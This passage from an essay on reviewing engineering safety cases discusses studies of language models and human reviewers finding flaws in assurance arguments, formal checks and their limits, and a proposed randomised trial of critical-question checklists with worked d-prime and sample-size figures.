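People also disagree about which of a model's objections are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two reviewers' ratings of defeaters from the same project as Viger's. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For a cruise control system, they gave the same rating to the stated reason for doubt in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. The number of objections counted as false alarms could therefore depend heavily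 on the reviewer.

*LLMs as Judges* had four models review four assurance cases. There was no agreed list of the flaws in those cases from which to calculate detection or false-alarm rates, so one researcher rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. Step-by-step instructions improved the average rating for informativeness from 3.2 to 1.5. The instructions told the models to describe each issue and suggest a remedy, so more informative reviews were to be expected. The average rating for coherence, which reflects how far a review avoids made-up or nonsensical statements, improved only from 2.6 to 2.3. The models' agreement about the quality of the cases was close to chance.

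One false alarm came from a safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers. Two claims, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little, had the same label, "G3". Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as unsupported, although the claim about giving too little did have support.

### Seeded defects, and what software can check exactly

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026), Bąba and Chudziak measured both missed defects and false objections. They took diagrams that people had made of the arguments in 112 short texts, and made faulty versions by inserting defects such as a duplicate label or a circular chain of support. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every diagram three times. It flagged 96% to 100% of the faulty diagrams at least once, depending on the type of defect. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct diagrams (9.8%) and gave inconsistent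 verdicts on 6.2% of them.

If a reviewer divided a safety case into 50 diagrams of this size and two contained a circular argument, the model would probably flag both at these rates, along with about five sound ones. False alarms were more common in diagrams that included an exception (13.8%, against 5.6% for the others), because the model sometimes treated a reason against an argument as support for it. That would be a serious weakness if the model had to record undercutting defeaters.

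An ordinary program can find all of these defects in about a millisecond, without false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first and using language models only for what can't be checked that way. Their results apply only to structural defects in small diagrams of three to ten nodes. They do not show how well a model would judge whether a test was realistic or an expert was qualified.

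Exact checks would also have missed most of what human reviewers have found. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed putting safety arguments or similar ones into formal logic, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. Graydon then examined the seven kinds of flaw that made up the 45 flaws found in the three-case study, and concluded that none of the seven could be detected from an argument's form alone.

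Graydon's example is an argument that banks are next to rivers, Desert Bank is a bank, and so Desert Bank is next to a river. A proof checker accepts it because it can't detect that "bank" has two meanings. Formal checks may still be worthwhile in a large safety case, but Graydon notes that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss formal errors.

### What the questions cost

At five minutes a question, asking four questions about each step of a 200-step case takes about 67 hours, before the reviewer examines any of the answers as new steps. Real cases can be much larger. *LLMs as Judges* cites air traffic control cases that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A second reviewer with no list of questions might find more problems in those 67 hours than the first reviewer finds with one.

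Answering critical questions can also become a formality. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". A team that treats its safety case as paperwork could treat a list of critical questions the same way.

A completed list may then give managers too much confidence. If a case has five serious flaws and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If engineers stop looking wherever a language model finds nothing, the flaws it misses will also create false confidence. Viger argues that the model's mistakes in this task create false doubt instead, because engineers review its defeaters as questions, but that is true only of the defeaters it invents.

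### A trial that would settle the matter

A good trial would use realistic safety cases with flaws that researchers had inserted deliberately. Each flawed step would also have a sound version. For example, the flawed version might cite tests with only new valves, while the sound version cites tests with valves of every age. Half the reviewers would see the flawed version of a given step and half the sound one, so the researchers could count detections and false alarms on the same material. Reviewers would also have to explain each objection, because someone could flag a flawed step for the wrong reason.

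*Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, 2022) is a partial precedent. Participants judged fallacies and reasonable arguments, with instructions to think either intuitively or analytically.

The researchers would randomly assign practising reviewers to three groups:

- **No aid:** reviewers work as they normally would.
- **General checklist:** reviewers get a list of general advice that takes as long to use as the critical questions.
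- **Critical questions:** reviewers label each step with a scheme and ask its questions.

All three groups would get equal training and time. Without a time limit, the critical questions might appear to work only because they made people spend longer on the review.

The people who write the flaws should not see the critical questions, because they might then write flaws that fit the list. Some of the flaws should span several steps, and some should require knowledge of the system. The scorers should not know which group a reviewer belonged to, and should count a repeated flaw once, to avoid the problem in the three-case study. Reviewers may also find real flaws that nobody planted, so a separate panel should judge those without knowing which group found them.

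Suppose each reviewer sees 20 flawed steps and 20 sound ones, with these results:

| | Flaws found | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Critical questions | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Reviewers given the critical questions found more flaws, but this may only be because they were readier to object. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell flawed steps from sound ones from the readiness to object. It converts the rates of objection to flawed and sound steps to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. d′ was 1.28 without an aid and 1.05 with the critical questions, so the reviewers who used the questions were worse at telling the two kinds of step apart. In a case with 20 flawed steps and 180 sound ones, reviewers using the questions would find four more flaws and raise 36 more false alarms. The extra false alarms might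 be worth accepting for a nuclear reactor, but perhaps not for a lift.

The trial would need many reviewers to detect a modest benefit. Suppose unaided reviewers find half of the 20 flaws on average, and their underlying detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 55 reviewers per group, or 165 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20-point improvement would take about 14 per group.

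Seeded flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The researchers could therefore base many of the seeded flaws on errors that accident investigators found in real safety cases, and change the details so that reviewers don't recognise the accident.
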